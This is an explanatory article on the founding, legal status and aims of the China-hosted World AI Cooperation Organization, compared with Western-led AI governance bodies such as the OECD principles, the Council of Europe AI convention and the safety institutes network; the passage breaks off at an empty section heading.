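# The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and its Western-led rivals

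## What was founded in Shanghai

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and by November China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. Its declared purpose is to promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance. China mainly emphasizes practical help for the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

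Western states already had forums for AI, including the AI work of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, and the Hiroshima Process of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. China and Russia belong to neither group. A new body sponsored by China therefore raises the question of whether governments will set the rules for AI together or in rival institutions. The answer depends partly on what the signatories created in Shanghai, which was legally less than the announcements suggested.

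The World AI Cooperation Organization is new, and China was still setting it up in November 2026. It is separate from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), the long-running yearly meeting in Shanghai where China first proposed the organization and later announced it.

### How states create an organization

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by agreement, with its own members, staff and legal identity. Unlike a summit, it continues to exist between meetings and can act in its own name.

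The treaty of the International Cocoa Organization, a body of cocoa-exporting and cocoa-importing states, shows what legal identity means in practice. A version published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, gives the organization "legal personality", meaning the capacity to make contracts, buy and sell property, and go to court. The same article leaves the privileges and immunities of its staff and members' representatives to a separate headquarters agreement with the host country. An organization in Shanghai would ordinarily need one too, since its staff will work on the territory of its most powerful member.

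States usually bring such a treaty to life in three steps, and most of the uncertainty about WAICO comes from running them together.

A government first signs a treaty, which accepts the text as final and signals that it means to join. Some treaties bind a state on signature alone. Where a treaty calls for ratification, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 obliges a signatory only not to act to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

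Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by a treaty, usually given after its parliament or cabinet approves. Some states call this step "acceptance" or "approval", which have the same legal effect under the Vienna Convention. A state that did not sign can often join later by "accession", which combines signature and ratification in one step.

The treaty then enters into force when its conditions are met, usually ratification by a set number of states, which can be as few as a handful. If a treaty sets no conditions, the Vienna Convention requires every state that negotiated it to consent to be bound. Until the treaty enters into force, the organization legally has no members, whatever its signatories are called.

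### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025 at the opening of that year's WAIC. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), the conference drew more than 1,500 leading figures from 73 countries and regions, and China also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan there. Shanghai was then only a preliminary choice of seat. A few days after the proposal, China Daily's vocabulary column *每日一词* (2025) put innovation first among the organization's hoped-for aims, describing a platform that would match some countries' supply of AI with other countries' demand.

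Xi Jinping, China's president, put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, later called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

Xi raised the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University, this was the first time China's top leader had formally raised it at a multilateral summit. Xi hoped that the organization would supply public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. That is a wider remit than matching supply with demand. The organization would overlap with the Western-led forums if it coordinated rules and standards,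 but mostly not if it only arranged training and technology deals.

In June 2026 China announced it was stepping up preparations and invited all parties to join. A month later it had an agreement ready to sign.

The ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's WAIC opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial...* (2026) also lists deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs among the signatories. Guterres and representatives of other countries and organizations attended without signing. The technology journalist Stan (2026) called the document a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, but its official title is "agreement". The difference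 has no legal weight, because under international law a document's status depends on whether the states intended to be bound by it, not on its title.

Xi announced the organization at the conference the next day, and Xinhua's headline credited "mankind" with creating the first body of its kind. No state had yet ratified the agreement. Xinhua had worded its report of the ceremony the evening before, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), more carefully, writing that WAICO "will be" an independent intergovernmental organization.

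More signatures followed within weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed on 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a Beijing news site's copy of a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. The 31 July signing was more modest than the earlier July ceremony. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while ambassadors signed for Iran and Sudan and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam.

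These eight bring the total to 37. On 9 November the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said there were 38 founding members, so one more state presumably signed on another date. In July, *Кабмин одобрил подписание соглашения о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), in the Russian parliament's newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta, had put the number at about 30. On 19 November, *Правительство РФ одобрило создание международной организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian trade publication Sostav.ru, still gave an older total of 29.

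The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which exercises most of the legislature's powers between its yearly sessions, ratified the agreement for China on 6 November 2026. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) prints the full one-sentence decision, which ratifies the agreement that China's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that lawmakers also passed a law against cross-border corruption and a revised Water Law at the same closing meeting. China was the first state to ratify, as foreign outlets such as Brasil de Fato, in *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial de...* (2026), reported within days.

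Russia came next, and its documents show the difference between signing and consenting more clearly than China's do. In July the Russian government issued an order that approved only signing the agreement. It instructed the digital ministry to sign, and Parlamentskaya Gazeta named the minister, Maksut Shadaev, as the signatory. (China's notice of the ceremony instead lists Maxim Oreshkin, a senior official in the Kremlin administration, among those who signed.) Four months later Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement itself. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported its publication on 18 November for the Russian state news service Vesti.

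The Russian decree also directs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government of the acceptance, which suggests that China is the depositary for the WAICO treaty. Multilateral treaties normally name a depositary to keep the original text and record which states have consented, and for many treaties it is the UN Secretary-General. If China has this role, it will keep the count of ratifications that brings the agreement into force. This is routine for host states and gives China no say over who may ratify, but it means Chinese announcements will probably remain the main source on the treaty's progress.

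### What the agreement contains

The agreement's articles are hard to find, though official summaries are readily available. The fullest accounts are the foreign ministry's notice of the signing ceremony and a CCTV report of 19 July, reprinted by the Shanghai financial news site Yicai as *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026). The CCTV report, which relies on unnamed officials, lists the subjects the agreement covers, including purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership, but does not give the rules for several of them.

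| Subject | What the official summaries give | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Promote cooperation on AI and its global governance; keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair" | Any binding duty that follows from these aims |
| Principles | The purposes of the UN Charter; joint consultation and shared benefit; a people-centred approach | How the organization would settle a dispute over their meaning |
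| Legal status | An independent intergovernmental organization | The exact powers and immunities that come with the status |
| Seat | Shanghai | The terms of a headquarters agreement with China |
| Organs | The agreement covers structure | The names, composition and powers of the organs |
| Voting | The agreement covers decision-making | One vote per state, weighted votes or consensus; any veto; the quorum |
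| Money | Nothing | Who pays, how much, and who approves the budget |
| Joining | The agreement covers membership; China welcomes more states | Conditions of entry, and who admits a new member |
| Leaving | Nothing | Notice periods, suspension and expulsion |
| Entry into force | Nothing | The number of ratifications and any waiting period |

Founding treaties ordinarily have articles on the subjects whose cells are empty. ICCO's *International Cocoa Agreement 2026* (2026), the latest treaty of the cocoa organization, has separate articles on votes, voting procedure, decisions, quorum and observers, and a chapter on the secretariat, the permanent staff who run an organization from day to day. An agreement that 38 governments were willing to sign very likely covers most of these subjects too. The public summaries omit them, but that doesn't mean the drafters left them open.

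WAICO may give each member state one vote. *Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024), a briefing note on several treaties then concluded or under negotiation, found that such agreements typically do. In Yicai's text, WAICO's members act on "sovereign equality", mutual respect and consultation, which fits that pattern but would fit a consensus rule equally well. Under consensus, any single member, including China, could block a decision. The phrase also doesn't show who would control WAICO day to day, since a secretariat that drafts the agenda and spends the budget can matter more than the formal vote.

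The states that signed on 30 and 31 July, after the ceremony, count as founding members just as the original 29 do. Neither Guo nor the ministry, in its notices, has mentioned a closing date for founding membership or any advantage that founders hold over later members. Some international bodies give founders privileges in voting or on the board, so the omission could matter to a state that is still deciding whether to join.

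On functions the accounts are fuller. The CCTV report describes three areas of future work:

- Capacity-building, which means help that lets a country build or use AI itself. The means are policy exchange, technical cooperation, training and joint research, and CCTV's report makes this the priority.
- A platform that matches supply with demand, so that countries pool what each has. It would encourage industrial cooperation and shared open-source development, meaning AI software and models that anyone may download and adapt.
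- Support for the United Nations, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024, and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

The 2025 proposal listed the matching platform first, but the 2026 account puts it second to capacity-building. The language on governance is also softer than in Xi's speech at Gyeongju eight months earlier. The 2026 account includes building policy consensus and sharing best practice, but omits the common technical standards that Xi had mentioned. This may reflect only what officials chose to stress to a domestic audience in the week of the signing, but it is also what one would expect if China had found developing countries more willing to sign up for training and technology than for rules.

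The same report has the most informative statement so far on how binding the agreement is. It calls WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says that joining does not affect a member's dealings with third parties and will not place unnecessary constraints on its AI development. If these statements are accurate, a country could belong to both WAICO and a Western-led body and give up little freedom in either. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that members come to think necessary. But nothing in the summaries suggests inspections, penalties or limits on the most capable AI systems, and an organization meant to police such systems would be unlikely to describe itself this way.

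Accounts from Russia and its neighbours word the aims a little differently. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among the objectives, along with the promotion of safe and ethical AI. The CCTV report also includes wider access, as a goal of capacity-building. Parlamentskaya Gazeta and Sostav.ru use almost the same words as the RCC, which suggests that all three drew on a shared official text. That text is possibly the agreement's article on aims, though a government press release would explain the wording just as well.

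WAICO is not a UN agency, despite the references to the UN Charter. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, describes it in an AI-generated summary of the launch as operating outside the UN system. The CCTV report also suggests that the two are separate, since it says WAICO will explore cooperation with the UN and other international bodies.

### Where the organization stands in December 2026

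At least two of the 38 founding members, China and Russia, have completed domestic approval of the agreement. Others may have done so with less publicity. It is impossible to tell how close the agreement is to taking effect without knowing how many ratifications it requires. WAICO could exist in law within weeks if the agreement requires three, but it could take a year or more if half the signatories must ratify, since many of them must take the treaty through a parliament.

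China's own statements are the best guide to the organization's status, and they suggest that it is not yet open. Three days after the ceremony, the CCTV report called the signing an important interim step and placed the organization's formal establishment in the future. On 9 November the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quoted the spokesman Guo Jiakun, who presented the ratification as proof of China's commitment to preparing the organization and promised to work towards making it operational. He would have had no reason to speak this way if the organization were already open. In the reported remarks, Guo did not name a head of the organization, mention a working secretariat or set a date for a first meeting. Appointments may since have been made out of public view, and China may be running an interim office in Shanghai, but neither would mean that the members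 have constituted the organization.

At the July conference, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, and new centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Caixin Global reports these as pledges by China rather than WAICO, so China can carry them out whether or not the agreement ever enters into force. At the same event, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a Central Asian regional office for WAICO, whose headquarters had not yet opened.

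Several events would show that the organization had moved from being announced to operating. The depositary, probably China, would declare the agreement in force. The members would then hold a first formal meeting, choose a head and approve a budget, and the organization would agree on its status in Shanghai with the Chinese government. China had announced none of these events as of Guo's statement in November.

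## The Western-led bodies and how they differ from it

Since 2019, Western governments have produced a set of principles, a code of conduct for companies, a treaty, a technical network and a series of summits, mostly through existing organizations, but they have not founded an equivalent of WAICO. These initiatives are harder to join than WAICO and focus more on rights and safety, but most have no more power over their members than WAICO is likely to have.

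| Body | Who may join | What it is for | What it can require | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | OECD members, and other states that adhere | Trustworthy AI that respects human rights and democratic values | Nothing binding | In use; revised in 2024 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that existing members approve | Research and advice on responsible AI | Nothing binding | Part of the OECD's AI work since 2024 |
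| G7 Hiroshima Process | The G7 and the EU; others may support it | A code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Nothing binding; companies may report | Reporting runs through the OECD |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Council members, states that helped draft it and the EU; others by invitation | AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | National measures, reports and independent oversight | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force |
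| Network of safety institutes | Ten members with technical institutes or offices | Shared methods for testing advanced AI | Nothing binding | Active under a new name |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Political declarations on AI | Nothing binding | Continuing, with a new host each time |

### Principles and codes from the OECD and the G7

The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They call for AI that supports inclusive growth, respects human rights and democratic values, and is transparent, secure and accountable. They also advise governments on policy. The principles are an OECD recommendation, so they carry political weight but are not legally binding.

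Countries outside the OECD can adhere to the principles too, and Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have done so. In June 2019 the G20, a group of major economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text. China has therefore accepted much of the OECD's language, but it has no vote when OECD members revise or interpret the principles.

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has a more explicit values test. Canada and France led its creation, and it started work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, including India, Mexico and the EU. The founders committed to AI that respects human rights and their shared democratic values. Guey, Bougault and colleagues describe joining GPAI as in effect "a declaration of political kinship" in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a 2026 draft study that compares WAICO with existing bodies.

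Existing members decide whether to admit an applicant to GPAI, and they have admitted countries outside the rich West, including Argentina, Brazil, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey. Brazil and Serbia have since become founding members of WAICO, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, so joining GPAI does not stop a state from joining WAICO. GPAI's experts produce research and advice that members do not have to follow. In July 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's own AI work and kept its name, with 44 members at the time.

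The G7 began the Hiroshima Process in 2023, when Japan held the chair, and published a code of conduct that October. Unlike the OECD's principles, the code is mainly for companies. It lists eleven actions for organizations that develop advanced AI, such as testing models for risks before release, reporting what the models can and cannot do, and protecting them from theft. Companies follow it voluntarily, and since 2025 the OECD has published reports from those willing to describe their practices. Governments outside the G7 can join a "Friends Group" that supports the process, but they do not share in the G7's decisions. About fifty joined at the group's launch in 2024.

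### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, the rule of law and democracy. The convention is the closest Western-led counterpart to WAICO's agreement in legal form. It also demands more of states than the other Western-led bodies do, both to join and after joining.

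The Council of Europe (2024) adopted the convention after negotiations that included the United States. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values", and the final articles build this preference into the rules for joining. Council members, the EU and the outside states that took part in the drafting could sign from the start. Any other state can join only if every existing party agrees and the Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, then invites it.

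The convention does not list democratic standards that applicants must meet, so in practice the test of an applicant's values is whether any party vetoes it. Invitations cannot begin until the convention is in force, so for now countries such as China and Kenya, which neither belong to the Council nor helped draft the convention, cannot join.

After a country joins, the parties may restrict its participation if it has lost its Council of Europe membership over serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. The Council expelled Russia, now a founding member of WAICO, in 2022 after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

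A party to the convention must adopt or keep measures to protect human rights, democratic processes, privacy and equality wherever AI could affect them. It must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to complain about violations, and consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights. It must also have an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the duties to these companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures.

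The convention has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore usually not cover a laboratory's most capable unreleased model.

Enforcement is also weak. Each party reports on its measures within two years of joining, and periodically afterward, to a conference of all the parties. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose fines. A party can leave with about three months' notice. A government that wanted rivals to prove they were limiting dangerous AI would find little more in the convention than in WAICO's summaries, although the convention would give it published duties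 to point to.

The convention has also been slow to take effect. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, more than twenty months after signing (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) still listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the EU's ratification. That ratification does not count towards the three because the EU is not a Council member state, and none of the EU's own members has signed separately. The three will therefore probably have to come from the fifteen Council members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

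States have signed both the convention and WAICO's agreement, but few have ratified either, and neither is known to be in force. China ratified its own proposal in less than four months, which is unsurprising because its leadership controls the legislature's agenda. Georgia has signed both. Serbia can sign the convention as a member of the Council of Europe, but by October it had signed only WAICO's agreement.

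### The network of safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes does technical work and makes no rules for states. Its members are government institutes and offices that study and test advanced AI. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources traces the network to a statement of intent on AI safety science, released at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. The United States hosted the first full meeting in San Francisco that November and was the network's first chair.

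In the network's founding mission statement, *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), the members say only that they "intend" to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries, "in line with our mandates". Each institute therefore remains subject only to its own government.

At a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, the network took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably mattered too, since the US government had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute that June.

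The United States remains a member. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not among them, and Kenya is the only African member.

The network met in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance on best practice. The guidance is for independent groups that test AI models. It covers how to define a test's purpose, how to make results comparable, and how to draw out a model's full abilities so that a test does not underrate them. It builds on a document from NIST, the US standards agency, so American technical work still shapes the network even though Britain coordinates it.

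This result is narrower than some early observers wanted. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged members to seek consensus on safety practices, particularly safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The 2026 guidance covers how evaluators should measure a model, but not what a company should do about the result. Common measurement methods are still useful to any later agreement, because two governments cannot enforce a limit on a capability that they measure differently.

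### The summits and China

China has taken part in one Western-led process from the start. Britain invited it to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, although some British politicians objected. China signed the summit's declaration along with the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together to understand the risks.

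The summits have no permanent members, secretariat or votes. The host chooses whom to invite and largely sets the agenda, so attending one summit doesn't entitle a country to attend the next.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' declaration. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign its statement. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made voluntary safety commitments there. France held the next summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and moved the emphasis from safety to investment and access. About sixty signatories, including China and India, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. India hosted the following summit in 2026.

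At the Paris summit, China signed a text that the two leading sponsors of the safety institutes had rejected. This weakens the simple explanation that China founded WAICO because the West had shut it out. China could take part in the summits only when the host invited it, whereas WAICO gives it a permanent seat and a headquarters on its own territory.

### A map of fifteen institutions

Guey and colleagues tried to measure these differences a month before WAICO's signing ceremony. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They used public documents to code fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions, choosing prominent examples from the Western-led, UN, regional and China-led efforts. For each, they recorded how it admits members, how much of its institutional structure is in place and what it emphasizes.

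To measure emphasis, Guey and colleagues gave each case 0, 0.5 or 1 for several families of principles. They then combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative result puts a body on the side of rights and safety, and a positive one on the side of sovereignty and development.

The EU AI Act, a binding law on AI in the EU's market, scores −2.0, the lowest value the formula allows. That score requires no emphasis on the three positive terms and full emphasis on both negative ones: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.

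The paper gives only total scores, and several combinations could produce WAICO's +2.0. A likely one is based on China's 2025 action plan, which the researchers used as a source. The plan's principles include respect for sovereignty, a development orientation, open cooperation, and safety and controllability, but not human rights. A score of 1 for each of these four principles and 0 for human rights would give (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1) = +2. If the researchers scored it this way, WAICO differs from the Western-led bodies because its founding statements omit human rights, though they do cover safety.

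The map's other axis shows breadth of membership, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body that any state may join. A separate formalization score, from 0 to 5, measures how much of an organization exists.

| Instrument or institution | Entry rule, as coded | Orientation | Breadth | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Open to all | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
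| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Open to all | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | Regional | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Open to all | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Open to all | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide | Regional | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Seoul summit | Club | −0.5 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
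| Global Partnership on AI | Values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI Principles | Capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Network of safety institutes | Values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Values | −1.5 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | Values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Regional | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

No multilateral body that existed before WAICO combined entry open to every state, no values test and an agenda that puts development first. Western-led bodies tend to emphasize rights and safety and limit their membership. The UN bodies are open to all states but pair development with human rights. The African Union and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, emphasize development but restrict membership. Only WAICO and China's own 2023 initiative, a declaration with no organization behind it, are both open to all states and strongly oriented to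 sovereignty and development.

This finding is plausible, but the map makes it look more exact than it is. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is also open to all, has a positive orientation score of +1.0 and received the highest mark for attention to the global AI divide. Guey and colleagues place it near the centre because of its commitment to human rights. That is reasonable, since their index has three positive terms and only two negative ones, so an instrument with full marks for everything would score +1.0 and the midpoint of the scale is +0.5 rather than zero. But WAICO is then only one point beyond UNESCO, and China's 2023 initiative is half a point beyond it, the smallest difference a coder could record.

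Small differences like these depend on individual judgments, and Guey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not formally test whether separate coders would agree. They also rated each case from 0 to 2 on closing the global divide, and gave zero to six of the eight Western-led cases, including the network of safety institutes. The network's zero seems too low. Development is clearly a secondary aim for it, but its members say in their mission statement that they want the benefits of AI shared "amongst countries at all stages of development".

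The researchers also chose the two axes in advance from theories of international institutions, not from the data. On a map with binding force as one axis, the EU AI Act would be at one end and nearly everything else, including WAICO, near the other. The claim that Western-led bodies select members by their values is also broader than the coding, which gives only four of the eight that label. In the same table, the summits are labelled as clubs, the EU law as regional and the OECD principles as having a capability test.

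Several of the study's comparison cases were out of date by June 2026. The study counts GPAI and the OECD principles as separate cases, although the OECD had merged its AI work with GPAI two years earlier, and it uses the old name of the safety institutes' network. It also treats every case except WAICO as operating, but the Council of Europe convention had one ratification at the time and was not in force.

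WAICO was a larger problem because the researchers had no agreement to read. They coded it from founding statements, which tend to be broader and more generous than negotiated law, and compared it with several finished legal texts. The official summaries published since the signing mostly support their description. Capacity-building is the stated priority, and the summaries list no political condition of entry. But they also omit the membership rules, so the evidence that WAICO has no values test is still China's word and the range of states that have signed.

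Guey and colleagues anticipate another objection, that the gap they identify exists only because they left out universal-membership bodies concerned with development, such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. They reply that such agencies have technical tasks and do not govern AI in general. This defends the narrow claim that no general-purpose AI organization had combined these features, but it doesn't show that developing countries had nowhere to seek help with AI.

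They think WAICO will most likely help developing countries form common positions for use elsewhere, acting more as a caucus with a headquarters than as a source of rival rules. They offer three predictions about its membership to test this view.

### WAICO's score after the signing

Guey and colleagues score formalization by giving a body one point for each of five features: a published charter, a permanent secretariat, funding, voting rules and a clearly defined membership. In June 2026 they gave WAICO 1 out of 5, the joint lowest score, which can now be updated. They do not say which feature earned the point, but it was probably the charter, because China's 2023 initiative also received 1 and was little more than a public text.

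| Point | What is known in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | States have signed a founding agreement, and official summaries are public | 1 |
| Secretariat | China has announced no head or permanent staff | 0 |
| Budget | China has announced no budget or rule on contributions | 0 |
| Voting rules | The agreement covers decision-making, but the summaries do not give the rules | 1 |
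| Defined membership | The agreement covers membership, and China counts 38 founding members | 1 |
| Total | | 3 |

The points for voting rules and membership rest partly on a 19 July Xinhua report that lists both among the agreement's contents. A stricter coder who wanted to see the voting rules before giving a point for them would reduce the total to 2, and one who also required a charter's full text to be public would reduce it to 1. The agreement is not known to be in force, but the study gave the Council of Europe convention 4 points before it was in force, so it is more consistent to credit WAICO for what its signatories have agreed.

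On that basis, 3 is the fairest score for WAICO. The G7 Hiroshima Process and the network of safety institutes also score 3, and GPAI scores 4, although all three are already operating.

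## The case for an organization open to every state

Supporters of WAICO defend the two features that set it apart from the Western-led bodies: any state may join, and its agenda puts development first. Yao and colleagues (2026), researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, develop the reasoning most fully in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a report on trends in AI governance. They call for closer cooperation between rich and developing countries and describe WAICO as a key platform for it. Chinese officials argue along similar lines, and together their case has four steps:

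1. A few countries and companies control most of the computing power, data, models and skilled people that AI requires.
2. The groups that write international principles for AI mostly choose their members by wealth, shared values or invitation.
3. Most governments therefore live with rules and products that others designed, and have little chance to change either.
4. An organization that any state may join, and that helps its members build and use AI, would give them both a say and a share of the benefits.

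The stakes are high if AI is as useful as its advocates expect. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls AI's potential benefits enormous in the summary of its preliminary report and expects careful use of AI to help countries reach their development goals.

Yao and colleagues worry especially about dependence. A country that cannot train its own models must rent foreign ones, and its citizens' data may help foreign companies improve the products the country then pays to use. Once its ministries and hospitals have built their systems on one company's cloud, switching becomes expensive. It also often has too few specialists to attend the many meetings where others discuss the rules.

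Supporters of open membership also argue that an exclusive group cannot deal with cyberattacks, deepfakes and autonomous weapons alone, because these cross borders. This safety argument doesn't depend on sympathy for poorer countries. On this view, a values test for membership is impractical as well as unfair, because it leaves out governments whose cooperation the members need.

Xi (2026) made the moral claim more strongly in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI". He was probably alluding to the countries that earlier industrial revolutions left behind. He presented WAICO as China's answer to a call from the Global South.

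When China proposed the organization, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Yao and colleagues advise China not to make its help conditional on a partner's political system, or on the partner giving up other suppliers, but the official summaries of the agreement contain no such guarantee. Members must also be states, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, could hardly join an organization whose host claims it as Chinese territory.

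### The 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan

China set out the programme behind WAICO in two non-binding documents, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. It later submitted both to a UN commission on science and technology (China, 2025).

The 2023 initiative is mainly a statement of principles. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also calls on countries that supply AI abroad to obey the customer's laws and not to use the technology to manipulate public opinion or interfere in politics. China also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries' AI. This was fairly clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips to China that week.

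The 2025 plan is more practical. The first three of its thirteen points cover the opportunities of AI, innovation, and the use of AI across industries. The other ten cover infrastructure, open-source development, data, energy, standards, use by governments, safety, the UN's Global Digital Compact, capacity-building, and the participation of companies and researchers. The official summaries of WAICO include only some of these subjects.

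| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2025 plan | WAICO's stated aims and functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Equal rights for all states; suppliers obey local law | A guiding principle | Members act on "sovereign equality" |
| Access and skills | Aid to developing countries | Training, joint laboratories, events to match suppliers with buyers | Capacity-building is the priority; a matching platform comes next |
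| Open source | AI available on open-source terms | Shared platforms and documentation; free flow of "non-sensitive" resources | Support for open-source development |
| Infrastructure | No programme | Clean power, networks, data centres and computing power | No separate function |
| Standards | Standards based on broad consensus | Work through existing international standards bodies | RCC lists harmonized technical standards; CCTV does not |
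| Safety | Testing by level of risk; human control; caution in military use | Shared information on threats, emergency response, traceable AI services | A general aim of safe AI |
| United Nations | Talks within the UN on a new AI institution | The UN as "main channel" | Support for the UN from outside it |

Most of the development proposals became functions of WAICO, while safety remained mainly a general aim. China's 2025 plan, for example, suggested platforms through which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. These platforms would have done work similar to that of the Western-led network of safety institutes, but the official summaries do not mention them.

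WAICO's role in standards is less clear. CCTV's account doesn't mention them, but the RCC, the regional communications body, lists harmonizing them first among WAICO's main functions. Xi also called for closer coordination of rules and technical standards in his July 2026 speech, so China probably still wants to harmonize them. Some developing countries might welcome common standards they had helped write.

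The largest change is that China founded WAICO outside the UN. In 2023 it had supported talks "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. In the 2025 plan, before founding WAICO, it again treated the UN as the main channel, backed the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI, and did not mention the organization. Supporters therefore have to explain why WAICO's help needed a separate institution.

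### What founding members want

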